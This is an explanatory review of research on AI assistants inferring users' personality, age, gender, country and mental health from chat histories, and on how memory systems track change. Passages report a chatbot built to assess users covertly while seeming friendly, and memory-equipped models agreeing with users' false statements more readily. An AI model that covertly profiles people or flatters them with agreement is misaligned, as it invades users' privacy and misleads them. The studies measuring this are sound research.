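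The average correlation was 0.44 for the secret assessor, 0.22 for the friendly version and 0.12 for the plain assistant. The plain assistant would have put people in the correct half of the population about 54% of the time. Users found the secret assessor as natural and pleasant to talk to as the friendly version, so they had no obvious reason to suspect it.

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) of ETH Zurich collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people, or about 93 per person. They also had these people's personality test results, and used both to train RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to place a person at one of three levels on each trait.

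Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Euronews) that the trained model reached at most 61% accuracy. It did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories. If the three levels of a trait were equally common, 61% would be nearly twice the accuracy of random guessing, but if half the participants were at the middle level, it would be only 11 percentage points better than always answering "middle".

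Cögendez and colleagues say that the model beat random guessing "in multiple cases", a modest claim given that they tested five traits and many kinds of chat. Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. For extraversion, it was 44% higher than the baseline, in relative terms, on chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, accuracy rose to about 48%, and the model would still have put about half the people at the wrong level.

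The topic of a conversation affects how much an assistant can infer about someone's personality. It can learn little about how sociable someone is from a request to fix a spreadsheet, and more from a long account of an argument with a friend. A person who uses an assistant only for work could build up years of history with hardly any evidence about their temperament.

### Personality from diaries and interviews

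Models infer personality more accurately when people talk about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used recordings from more than 160 people, who either said whatever was passing through their minds or kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models scored each person's Big Five traits from the transcripts. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as friends' ratings have in other research, and the average of the seven models' scores agreed best.

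The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It later says that the researchers did not test how AI compares with friends or family. They compared its results with typical figures from earlier studies of other people. The result is still striking for a few minutes of speech, but it doesn't show that AI understands someone better than their family or friends do.

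Some of the same researchers then used the diaries to look for signs of mental health problems. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) studied 108 people who spoke for about a minute a day, usually for two weeks, about the most significant event of their day, producing roughly 1,800 words each. Six models rated the transcripts for problems such as anxiety and low mood, withdrawal from others, and lack of self-control. The models' averaged ratings correlated with participants' ratings of themselves at 0.42. However, the diary prompt asked people how they had behaved and felt, and a chat about a spreadsheet doesn't include that information.

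Interviews gave a much worse result. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) asked three models to score the Big Five personality traits from interviews with 518 American adults about stressful and emotional experiences. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. No correlation was higher than 0.25, and conscientiousness was the only trait on which any model got above 0.15. When the researchers sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, the models chose the right level for 14% to 42% of people, depending on the model and the trait. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed below 0.10.

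The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Wright and colleagues averaged the results of seven models, whereas the interview researchers used one model at a time, including one of OpenAI's smaller models. The interviewers also asked set questions, which may reveal less of a person's character than free speech does.

The models that did badly at inferring traits from the interviews were very consistent. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time. A user who asks an assistant twice to describe their character might likewise get the same answer and take this as a sign that it is right.

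A different company's model would be a poor check on an inferred trait. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. The two models' personality scores correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, but even their combined scores correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at only 0.18 to 0.31. The questionnaire had just two items per trait, but the usual correction for that noise would raise those figures only to about 0.25 to 0.48. The models probably learned from similar text and so picked up similar ideas of how an outgoing person sounds.

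Training a model on people whose scores are known can make its inferences much more accurate for some traits. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, reused the same 518 interviews. When they asked GPT-5 mini for scores without further training, the best correlation was 0.16, so a newer model was no improvement. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and their questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. In the better of two training runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. For openness, it was slightly below zero in both runs. For extraversion, it was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, although the settings were identical.

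The high figures may not carry over to other people. The 518 people came from five projects, each with its own interview questions. The trained model may have learned partly to recognise a firefighter or a student and give the scores typical of that group. If so, it would do worse at telling one firefighter from another. The researchers also tested it on only one set of held-out people.

The poor result for openness is partly due to the questionnaire. Answers to its two openness questions correlated so weakly with each other that even a perfect measure of the trait would be expected to correlate with the questionnaire score at only about 0.65. That is still well above zero, so the questionnaire doesn't fully explain the poor result.

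Accuracy depends on how much a person says as well as the kind of conversation. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.37 for a model trained on more than three million job interviews, and much closer agreement for models given two-hour interviews.

Translated into the chance of putting someone in the right half of the population, and assuming bell curves, the correlations look like this:

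| What the model read | Correlation with self-report | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 15 messages to a plain assistant, average of five traits | 0.12 | 54% |
| An interview, no special training, best trait | 0.25 | 58% |
| Two years of Facebook posts, best trait | 0.31 | 60% |
| Two weeks of one-minute diaries, average of five problems | 0.42 | 64% |
| 15 messages to a chatbot secretly assessing the user, average of five traits | 0.44 | 65% |
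| An interview, after training on other people's scores, best trait | 0.72 | 76% |

An assistant that profiles someone from their everyday requests most resembles the case in the first row, though it has far more than 15 messages to work with.

### Age, gender and country from 1,057 chat histories

Facts about a person's background should be easier to infer than their temperament. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 was good at inferring such facts from Reddit comments, but the researchers had to work out the correct answers themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) instead asked users for their age bracket, gender and country. They collected these answers in February 2026, along with complete ChatGPT histories, from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

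Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. The researchers therefore used a language model, Llama 3.3, to find and remove messages in which people directly stated things like their age, gender or religion. They then gave the same model what was left of 1,057 histories and asked it to infer those three attributes.

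They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Suppose a group includes 100 women, and a model labels 60 people as women, 50 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 50 out of 60, or 0.83. Its recall, the share of the women that it finds, is 50 out of 100, or 0.50. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 0.63. The formula pulls the result toward the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score well by labelling only the few people it is sure of, or by labelling everyone. A weighted F1 works out the score for each group separately and then averages them, counting larger groups for more.

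Zaman and Garimella report that the model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, all well above what it would have scored by always choosing the most common group. Most of the evidence for gender and country appeared in the first 5% of a person's history.

Place names may partly explain the score for country. The paper's introduction mentions software that removed named places, but its methods section describes that software only as part of a separate count of what people disclose. The message filter covered statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. If a question about traffic in Lagos stayed in, the model could easily have inferred that the writer was Nigerian. Many of the Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, which would also have helped the model identify their country.

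An average weighted by group size can hide a complete failure on a small group. The model didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also mistook half of the women for men, and put about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain.

In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, 174 were men. A program that answered "man" every time would be correct about 82% of the time and have a weighted F1 of 0.74, without identifying any of the 38 women.

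The researchers examined 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses to see where the errors came from, and found four stereotypes. The model took technical subjects as a sign of being male, technical skill of being Western, fluent English of being American, and up-to-date interests of being young. A model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, but these explanations were consistent with the errors.

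More data tends to cancel out random errors, but it can make systematic errors like these worse, as with the parent's photos of the golf course. If a woman who programs for a living asks ChatGPT about code every day, each conversation gives the model more apparent evidence that she is a man.

Zaman and Garimella describe two separate harms. People who fit the stereotypes lose their privacy because the model infers who they are from messages that don't say so, while those who don't fit are assigned traits they don't have. If an assistant made such an error without telling the user what it had inferred, it could give a 50-year-old in Lahore advice meant for a young man in Ohio.

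The 212 Indian users also donated their Google searches and their YouTube searches and viewing histories. These were better evidence of religion and income, while the chats were better evidence of age, education and voting preference. A company that holds both, as Google does, could use each for the traits it predicts better. The researchers also had data on caste, but didn't test whether the model could infer it because they didn't want to legitimize such profiling.

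### What a model can recover from talk about mental health

People who discuss their mental health reveal more than they may intend, although the best measurement so far comes from invented conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues had Claude play 240 people, each based on a profile from a large American health survey, in conversations with a chatbot. Claude was told to speak casually, keep personal information private by default and stay vague about anything too sensitive. Another model then tried to reconstruct 21 facts about each person, including age, occupation, depression and use of medication.

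It recovered between 33% and 41% of each profile, or about seven to nine facts. When it inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Three guesses will almost always include the answer when a fact has only two or three possible values, so the second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive.

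Conversations about feeling low unsurprisingly reveal something about a person's mental health, but shorter conversations and milder distress gave people little extra protection. However, Claude had the answers while it played the person, and it may have hinted at them more neatly than people do. The researchers found about the same amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts, but they didn't test whether a model could infer as much from those.

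### Real chats are harder than invented ones

There is evidence that tests on invented conversations overstate how accurately models infer traits. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama 3.3 list users' lasting attributes from conversations with real people and with invented users from earlier tests. Hired readers then judged whether each attribute was acceptable. The share they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real people than for invented users.

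The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the attributes that readers were unsure of. It classed 54% as overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 20% had no visible support in the chat. A further 16% were details of a task recorded as facts about the user, such as an applicant's five years in marketing, taken from a made-up cover letter the user had requested. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had complained about both overgeneralisation and this kind of mix-up.

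These readers didn't know the users, so they could judge whether a chat supported a claim but not whether the claim was true, which only the user could say. For example, someone who asks for one translation into French may be learning the language. The readers also disagreed with one another a good deal, with a kappa of 0.31. ChatGPT's saved memories, most of which restate what the user said, stay closer to the evidence than these attributes did.

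Many of the mistakes are easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the readers' judgments to flag weakly supported attributes, then had the original model revise or remove them. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that readers accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. The small model flagged 93% of the bad attributes, but about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were fine. That rate of false alarms is acceptable if a flag only leads to softer wording, such as "once asked for a French translation".

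### Why a false description can feel right

Asking people whether a description fits them is a weak test of its accuracy, because people readily accept descriptions that could fit many others. In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what he said was an individual description. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. He had given them all the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. It included statements that they wanted other people to like them and tended to be critical of themselves.

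People often accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The statements are true of nearly everyone at some time, and a reader who believes the text is about them will search their memory for an occasion that fits. Readers also accept a description more readily when it is flattering.

An assistant can make a generic description more convincing by attaching real details to it. Suppose it tells Hannah that she is capable but doubts herself before big decisions, as she did over the resignation letter. She remembers asking about the letter, and like most people she has doubted herself before a big decision, so the description may feel uncannily accurate even if the letter was for a friend. ChatGPT's record that a user fears failure in career decisions would also fit many people who never had that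 conversation.

The effect should make us cautious about high ratings for broad claims about character, and about the Gumbo participant's feeling of being "so validated". It is much less of a worry for specific claims, since few people would agree that they were moving across the country with a roommate next month if they weren't. Researchers could test for the effect by showing people their own profile and a stranger's without saying which is which. If people rated the two about equally, the ratings would reflect how vague the profiles were.

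A Barnum statement can also be true but useless to an assistant. If nearly every user worries before a big decision, recording that about one user gives the assistant no reason to answer that user differently.

### How one chat can look like strong evidence

An assistant can also be overconfident about a specific claim, because a record that fits the claim is often weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 5% of users are training for a long race, and 60% of them have a record of asking about running shoes, compared with 10% of everyone else. If Hannah has such a record, the probability that she is training for a long race is only 24%, because most users with that record are not in training.

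The record fits the claim so well that 60% or more might seem about right. But out of 1,000 users, 50 are in training, and 30 of them have the record. Of the 950 who aren't in training, 95 have it too, perhaps because they jog a little or needed comfortable shoes for a job on their feet. That makes 125 people with the record, of whom only 30 are in training:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

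Only 5% of users are training for a race. Hannah's question about the shoes raises the probability that she is one of them to nearly 25%, so she probably isn't. An assistant that infers she is training has overlooked the base rate.

Memory systems can make this much worse by storing the same chat several times. One conversation about shoes might leave a saved memory ("asked about running shoes"), a line in a summary ("looking for running gear") and an inferred attribute ("is a runner"). If software treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, it multiplies the 60% and the 10% by themselves three times:

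(0.05 × 0.60³) / (0.05 × 0.60³ + 0.95 × 0.10³) = 0.0108 / 0.01175 = 92%

The probability has risen from 24% to 92%, although Hannah has asked only one question. It should still be 24%, because the second and third records would exist whenever the first did, whether or not she was in training.

Three separate chats would be better evidence, but they would justify 92% only if they were independent. Chats rarely are. For example, someone buying shoes for a daughter on the school team might ask about them in three separate chats in a week.

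Assistants that just put records in a prompt don't do this calculation, and how much extra weight a language model gives a repeated claim will vary. But three lines about running in a prompt look like more evidence than one. Dash and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT's old memories influence its new ones, which suggests that copied claims may be common. A system that kept a pointer from each claim to the original event, as PersonaTree does, could at least detect that all three lines came from the same chat and count it once.

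### From a group to one person

An error rate that is low enough for targeting a large group can be far too high for describing one person. Suppose a political campaign wants to send a frightening message to anxious people, and a model's anxiety scores correlate with the truth at 0.42, the average for the ratings from diaries. If the campaign picks 100,000 people whom the model rates above average, about 64,000 of them will be, compared with 50,000 if it picks at random. The campaign benefits without needing to know which 36,000 were mistakes. According to Desmarais, the ETH Zurich researchers considered the risk to individuals quite small but saw "major risks at large scale", such as propaganda campaigns.

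If an assistant wrongly places a user in the more anxious half of the population, the mistake may affect many of its answers to her, and correct inferences about other people don't help her. Stronger labels are even less reliable. With the same correlation, only about 28% of the people whom the model places in the most anxious tenth of the population belong there. A profile is more likely to describe someone as "an anxious person" than as "slightly more anxious than average", so it tends to contain the less reliable kind of claim.

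An average score can also misstate how accurate inferences are for a particular user. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model inferred country with a weighted F1 of 0.86, but it was right only half the time for Pakistanis. A model that relies on what is typical may be right more often overall, but its errors then fall mainly on people who are unusual for their group. The system can't easily warn Pakistani users that its inferences about their country are less reliable, because it would first have to identify them as Pakistani.

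How accurate an inference needs to be depends on what the assistant does with it. A guess that is right two times in three may justify asking a question. After reading two weeks of someone's diary, an assistant could reasonably ask whether they had been feeling anxious, but it should not record that they are an anxious person and use that to advise them about a job.

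## Can assistants follow change and connections in a person's life?

Martin's assistant may have been right about his tiredness in March but out of date by June. Recent tests suggest this failure is common. Memory systems often find an old fact but miss the newer one that replaced it. Some systems that rewrite their memories to stay current also lose facts that never changed.

### Why change is harder to follow than facts

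To follow a change in someone's life, a system needs at least two records and has to put them in order. The date of a chat doesn't always show when an event happened, because someone who mentions in June that they hated moving to Bristol may have moved in January or ten years earlier.

The system also has to detect when a new record replaces an old one, even if the two look unrelated. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they like pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and mentions in a later session that they are exploring gluten-free food. When this user asks where to eat, software that searches for similar records may retrieve the one about pizza and miss the one about the allergy. *TransMem* (2026) therefore proposes storing the change itself as a record, alongside the ordinary facts.

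A new record doesn't always replace an older one. As *HabitusMem* (2026) points out, a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. A memory that holds only what users said and did also can't distinguish a one-time instruction from a standing preference.

How quickly a system should accept a change depends on what has changed. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates facts, habits and preferences. A new job changes a fact at once. A habit adapts to circumstances and may change back, as when someone runs every morning to train for a marathon and stops after the race. Preferences tend to drift slowly, for example from fast food towards healthier meals. All of these are harder to follow than a trip with a known date, such as the Singapore trip in OpenAI's example.

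A short run of events can also look like a trend when nothing has changed. Suppose someone sleeps badly on 30% of nights, at random. The chance that any given three nights in a row are all bad is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But 90 nights contain 88 overlapping three-night runs, so on average more than two of those runs will be all bad. An assistant that treats three bad nights in a row as the start of a decline will probably raise at least one false alarm every three months.

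### Preferences that change over many conversations

Jiang and colleagues built an early test of this problem, PersonaMem. They had GPT-4o write the lives of 20 invented people and more than 180 histories of their conversations with a chatbot, each up to 60 sessions long. Fifteen models each read the histories and chose the best of four replies to new messages from the user. The wrong replies relied on outdated or irrelevant information. The best models, which included GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, were right 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

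The models were better at describing a change than at acting on it. On average, they identified the reason for a change 72% of the time and the full sequence of a user's preferences 62% of the time, but chose a recommendation that fit the user's current preference only 43% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a question about the whole sequence leads a model to work through each change. A request for dinner ideas doesn't prompt that step, so an assistant that can correctly report that someone has given up gluten could still recommend pizza. Those models are now old, but in a later version of the test, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 still relied on outdated preferences about a quarter of the time.

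Most tests of memory check only whether an answer includes the right facts. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduce a test called Memora that also penalises outdated ones. Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer should reflect and a list of outdated facts that it should avoid. The score is

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

where P is the share of the current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of the outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the length of both lists together.

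Suppose a user has moved from Leeds to Bristol, has given up meat and now finishes work at seven. She asks where to eat on Friday. The answer should reflect those three facts and avoid two outdated ones, that she lives in Leeds and that she loves steak. The assistant suggests a vegetarian restaurant in Bristol with a table at half past seven, and adds another vegetarian place in Leeds. It has included all the current facts (P = 1) and avoided one of the two outdated ones (A = 0.5). Two of the five items are outdated facts, so λ is 0.4:

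1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

This answer would get full marks on a test that checked only for current facts. The penalty is still mild. If the assistant had also suggested a steakhouse, it would have scored 0.6, even though two of its three suggestions would have been useless.

In Memora, Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems on ten invented professionals, with histories covering a week, a month or a quarter. The language models read as much of the history as fitted in the prompt. Between the weekly and the quarterly histories, the best score out of 100 fell from 72 to 41 for remembering facts, from 69 to 53 for recommendations, and from 30 to 11 for reasoning, such as working out how much of a monthly budget is left. The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, to write their answers. A better model might help less than expected, though,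 because all 25 reasoning errors the researchers examined involved incomplete retrieval.

Of 25 bad recommendations that Uddin and colleagues examined, though, 16 happened because the system was still using an old preference. For example, it suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. The memory systems lost more points for outdated facts as the histories grew. The language models lost fewer, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted in the prompt.

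### Evidence scattered across apps

People rarely mention that they have formed a habit. In Xie and colleagues' test, the system has to work out the habits and preferences of ten people from what they do. The evidence is spread over 15 simulated months and 16 apps, including shopping, fitness and messaging.

Systems that kept old and new records side by side handled changed preferences better than systems that merged them. A-Mem, which revises its existing notes, scored 89% on recently changed preferences after six months of records and 39% after 15 months. HippoRAG2, which adds each new statement beside the earlier one, fell from 88% to 63% over the same period.

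All five systems tested struggled to use what they knew about a user's habits. They scored between 52% and 57% when the question specified the kind of routine. Scores fell to between 5% and 10% in a second task, where the model received only a scene and had to give the right reminder. For example, given a Sunday at 9:15 with the coffee just poured, it had to remind the user of their 9:30 budget review. These results suggest that assistants are unlikely to offer the right help unprompted anytime soon.

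*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year in the lives of ten people, with about 14 events a day. The memory systems are given only the traces these events leave in sources such as messages, calendar entries, photos and health records. The best of three systems answered 55% of 2,003 questions correctly. Hindsight came second with 41%, although it had scored around 90% on older tests that used only chats. One user asked what cat-themed activity they had done with their child right after a neighbour came to thank them. Hindsight picked a cat-related event from a different month, matching the subject but not the order of events. Cheng and colleagues think the main unsolved problems are linking records across sources and reasoning about time.

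Wearable microphones would add hours of conversation to these traces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, questioned four systems at intervals as the record grew, so that no system could use anything that happened later. The two that kept the original text did better overall than the two that compressed it, and the one that compressed it most, to about a third of its length, did worst. When the systems answered questions about a simulated year in their own words, the best one overall got 79% right on the details of an event, but 38% on questions that depended on several events and 37% on questions about timing.

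### Linking people, events and areas of life

A system can attach a record to the wrong person even if every record is accurate. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in a test called AgingBench. In one of its invented histories, a user mentions their library membership number and, in later sessions, their uncle's number and their cousin's. The user's own number hasn't changed and is still on record.

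Over 50 sessions, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on facts like this fell from 99% to 62% when it relied on software that retrieved similar passages. It was still 94% accurate with the whole history in its prompt, so most of the errors came from what the software retrieved. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, the system rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave the user someone else's details, though the instructions discouraged it from declining.

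A link between two events may also be a coincidence. Suppose an assistant tracks 20 things about a man, such as his sleep, his spending and his brother's visits. That gives it 190 pairs to compare. Even if all 20 are unrelated, and the assistant accepts only links that would arise by chance 5% of the time, it will find nine or ten links on average. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation for each one. Even if the man really does sleep badly when his brother visits, the brother may be coming because he has heard that the man is having a hard time.

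None of these tests checks whether such a link is real. Xie and colleagues wrote a cause for every change in the lives they simulated, so they at least knew the right answers. Uddin and colleagues left social relationships out of Memora.

### A week of first-person video

In *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?*, Harris (2025) tested what a model could piece together about his own life. He wore a camera on his head for a week, recording 54 hours of video. He took a frame every 30 seconds, had GPT-4o mini describe it, and combined the descriptions into summaries covering a minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day. He then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further on these summaries. This changed the models' weights, whereas a memory system adds records to a prompt. The project cost $92.04.

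GPT-4o answered seven of 13 questions about Harris correctly, four approximately and two wrongly. It correctly said that he lived in Pittsburgh, had a cat and liked wrestling. It also identified him as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, although he had recorded nothing on campus. He thinks it must have inferred this from things like the work on his computer. Both models correctly said that he was allergic to peanuts and tree nuts, although no summary mentioned the allergies. Harris suspects that they inferred this from his sandwiches, which were made with a nut-free spread. But they may have guessed, since nuts are an obvious answer to a question about food allergies, and he didn't try the experiment on someone without food allergies.

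The models filled gaps in the video with made-up details. GPT-4o called his girlfriend Morgan and GPT-4o mini called her Kelsey, but both names were wrong. His Siamese cat, Ozark, was described as a fluffy grey cat named "Mow Mow". GPT-4o correctly gave his age as 28, but when he asked how it knew, it cited an invented birth date that would have made him 30.

More video didn't always help. After three days of it, GPT-4o mini inferred that Harris lived in Pittsburgh and had a cat. After the full week, it inferred that he lived in San Francisco and had a golden retriever. GPT-4o went from four correct answers to seven, but it repeated its early mistakes about his height and personality type. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the test covered only one person and 13 questions. A week was also too short to test whether either model could tell how his life was changing.

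### Summaries written from other summaries

Harris's summaries also show how a claim about character can get into a record. One summary of an hour of ordinary work and chores includes the claim that the hour reflects "his structured yet relaxed approach to life", which photographs of things like a laptop can't support. The model wrote each day's summary from hourly ones like this, without going back to the images.

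In the same way, an assistant could become increasingly certain of a mistake about Hannah. In its first summary, it writes that she may be moving to Bristol. In the next, it draws on the first summary and her cancelled gym membership, and writes that she is preparing to move. In May she asks about lunch in Leeds. The assistant is now working from the summary instead of the original chats, so it records that she is enjoying Leeds before she leaves. Her question should have counted against the move, but the assistant has treated it as supporting evidence. Tracing each claim to its source wouldn't expose the problem, because the gym and the lunch do come from separate chats.

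Researchers have mostly measured something simpler, which is how often memory systems lose true facts or fail to update them. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four forms of decay in AgingBench:

- In compression, the system drops a fact when it writes or rewrites its memory.
- In interference, similar records crowd out a fact that is still stored, as with the library numbers.
- In revision, the system answers with a version of a fact that is no longer current.
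- In maintenance, facts disappear after an event such as a change of the model that manages the memory.

After 50 sessions with GPT-6 Luna, the results for three of the ten memory systems show how the first three forms trade off against each other.

| How the system remembers | Facts lost from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
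| Keeps all the original text | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Keeps rewriting its memory to fit a limit | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The system that rewrote its memory rarely gave outdated answers, but it lost almost every fact that had stayed the same. People have little reason to repeat something that hasn't changed, so a stable fact may seem less important than recent conversation. Xie and colleagues traced one such loss, involving a user who had mentioned in a single email that they liked to learn from technical papers and webinars. One system recalled this correctly for the first nine months. By the end, records of workshops and cooking had displaced it, and the system described the user as a hands-on learner.

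The middle row is more encouraging, but that result depends on a good model. GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts when it managed its own notes. A newer model isn't always safer. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had been rewriting, the share of early facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had continued. A company could cause a similar loss with a routine upgrade, and its users might never find out why the assistant had forgotten facts about them.

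Zheng and colleagues found similar damage in a system called Mem0, which overwrites old memories. They retested it on questions that it had answered correctly when the questions first arose but got wrong at the end of the simulated year. It answered only 35% of these correctly even when it could retrieve five times as many memories, which suggests that most of the answers had been permanently lost.

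An assistant can keep everything a user has told it and still fail to follow how things changed. AgingBench also asks how many times something has changed, such as which shared office a user works from. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-6 Luna could usually name the current office, but its accuracy at counting the changes fell to near zero as the number of changes grew. The models in PersonaMem did better with sequences, but they only had to recognise the right one among four options, and the preferences changed no more than a few times. An assistant that can't tell whether someone has changed jobs twice or six times shouldn't infer that the person is restless.

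These scores probably overstate how well assistants do, because each question specified which fact to recall. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked for work that depended on the fact, such as an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail.

### Simulated lives and real forecasts

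Nearly all of this evidence, apart from Harris's week, comes from invented lives. Zheng and colleagues based part of their test on real video of six people over seven days, but the sound was too patchy to transcribe, so they had a language model write the conversations.

Researchers have good reasons to use invented people, because months of someone's real messages and health records are very private, and because the correct answers about an invented life are already known. But invented lives also leave more complete records than real ones. Xie and colleagues made sure that every change left evidence in the apps, and Cheng and colleagues added phone records wherever a question would otherwise have had no answer. A real person may lose interest in a career without knowing why, and leave no trace of it until they resign.

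Uddin and colleagues argue that a system that fails Memora is unlikely to do well in real life, which is harder than their simulation. Real evidence is probably more ambiguous. But Memora's simulated users have an average of 155 conversations in a week, whereas the ChatGPT users who donated their chats to the ETH Zurich study had about 93 each in total. A real assistant will often have fewer outdated facts that could cause errors, but also less evidence of any kind.

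*HorizonBench* (2026) narrows the gap a little. It ties each change of preference to an event in the user's life, and it bases the way its invented users change on data that follow real people over time. It also releases those data so that others can study how real preferences shift.

None of these tests checks a system's forecasts about real people against what later happens to them, which is what judging a claim like the one about Hannah's move would require. Researchers would need to record the forecasts, follow the people for months, and compare the results with those of a rule that always predicts no change. That rule would be hard to beat, because in most months most people keep the same job, home and partner. The researchers would also have to keep the forecasts from influencing the assistant's answers, since an assistant that kept showing Hannah flats in Bristol might help bring about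 the move it had predicted.

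## Do assistants know when to leave personal knowledge out?

An assistant can make an answer worse by using personal information, even if that information is accurate and up to date. Someone who asks how mortgages work doesn't need to hear about their love of hiking. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most models included personal information in answers where it was irrelevant, and many sided with users more readily when given information about them. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the irrelevant remarks, but they have had less success reducing the added agreement, which users are less likely to notice.

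### Personal details where they don't belong

*OP-Bench*, published in January 2026, compares the same models with and without memory. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology took an existing set of long conversations and treated one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. They had language models write 1,700 test questions, which people then checked.

Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others are bait: they resemble something the user cares about but don't call for personal information. A third group tests sycophancy with a false statement of fact, a one-sided moral claim or a question about something the user never told the assistant. A language model scored the answers to all three kinds from 0 to 1.

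The largest group, 882 questions, tests repetition. It covers different questions about the same interest, and the score is

S = 1 − s

where s is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers. If the answers have an average similarity of 0.6, the assistant scores 0.4. This is a crude measure, because answers about one interest ought to have something in common.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, first without memory and then with each of four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it.

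Those drops look worse than they are because the comparison is with a model that has no memory. That model can't mention a user's love of cooking, so it gets a near-perfect score on unrelated questions, which no assistant with a memory could beat. It would also be useless to anyone who wanted an assistant to remember them.

The questions containing false statements are a fairer comparison, since a model can agree with a falsehood without knowing anything about the person who said it. Memory also lowered scores for resisting these statements, from 81 to between 38 and 44 for GPT-4o mini and from 92 to between 52 and 60 for Qwen3-32B.

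Systems with better recall tended to over-personalise more. On a separate recall test, GPT-4o mini scored 78% with a memory system called MemOS and 49% with simple retrieval of similar passages. On *OP-Bench*, MemOS cut the model's score by half and simple retrieval cut it by a third. But poor recall doesn't prevent over-personalisation, since a third system, Mem0, scored 6% on the recall test and still cut the *OP-Bench* score by 44%.

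To find out why assistants use memories they should leave out, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt as it produces the next word. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that models struggle to ignore a preference in the prompt. However, high attention doesn't prove that the memories caused the bad answers.

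*PersistBench* tested 18 models, most of them newer, on 500 cases, each with a question and about ten memories. In 200 cases, a memory from one area of life could leak into the answer to a question about another. In another 200, the memories include a belief or self-image that the model might flatter. In the last 100, a good answer depends on a memory, so a model can't do well on the whole test by ignoring the memories.

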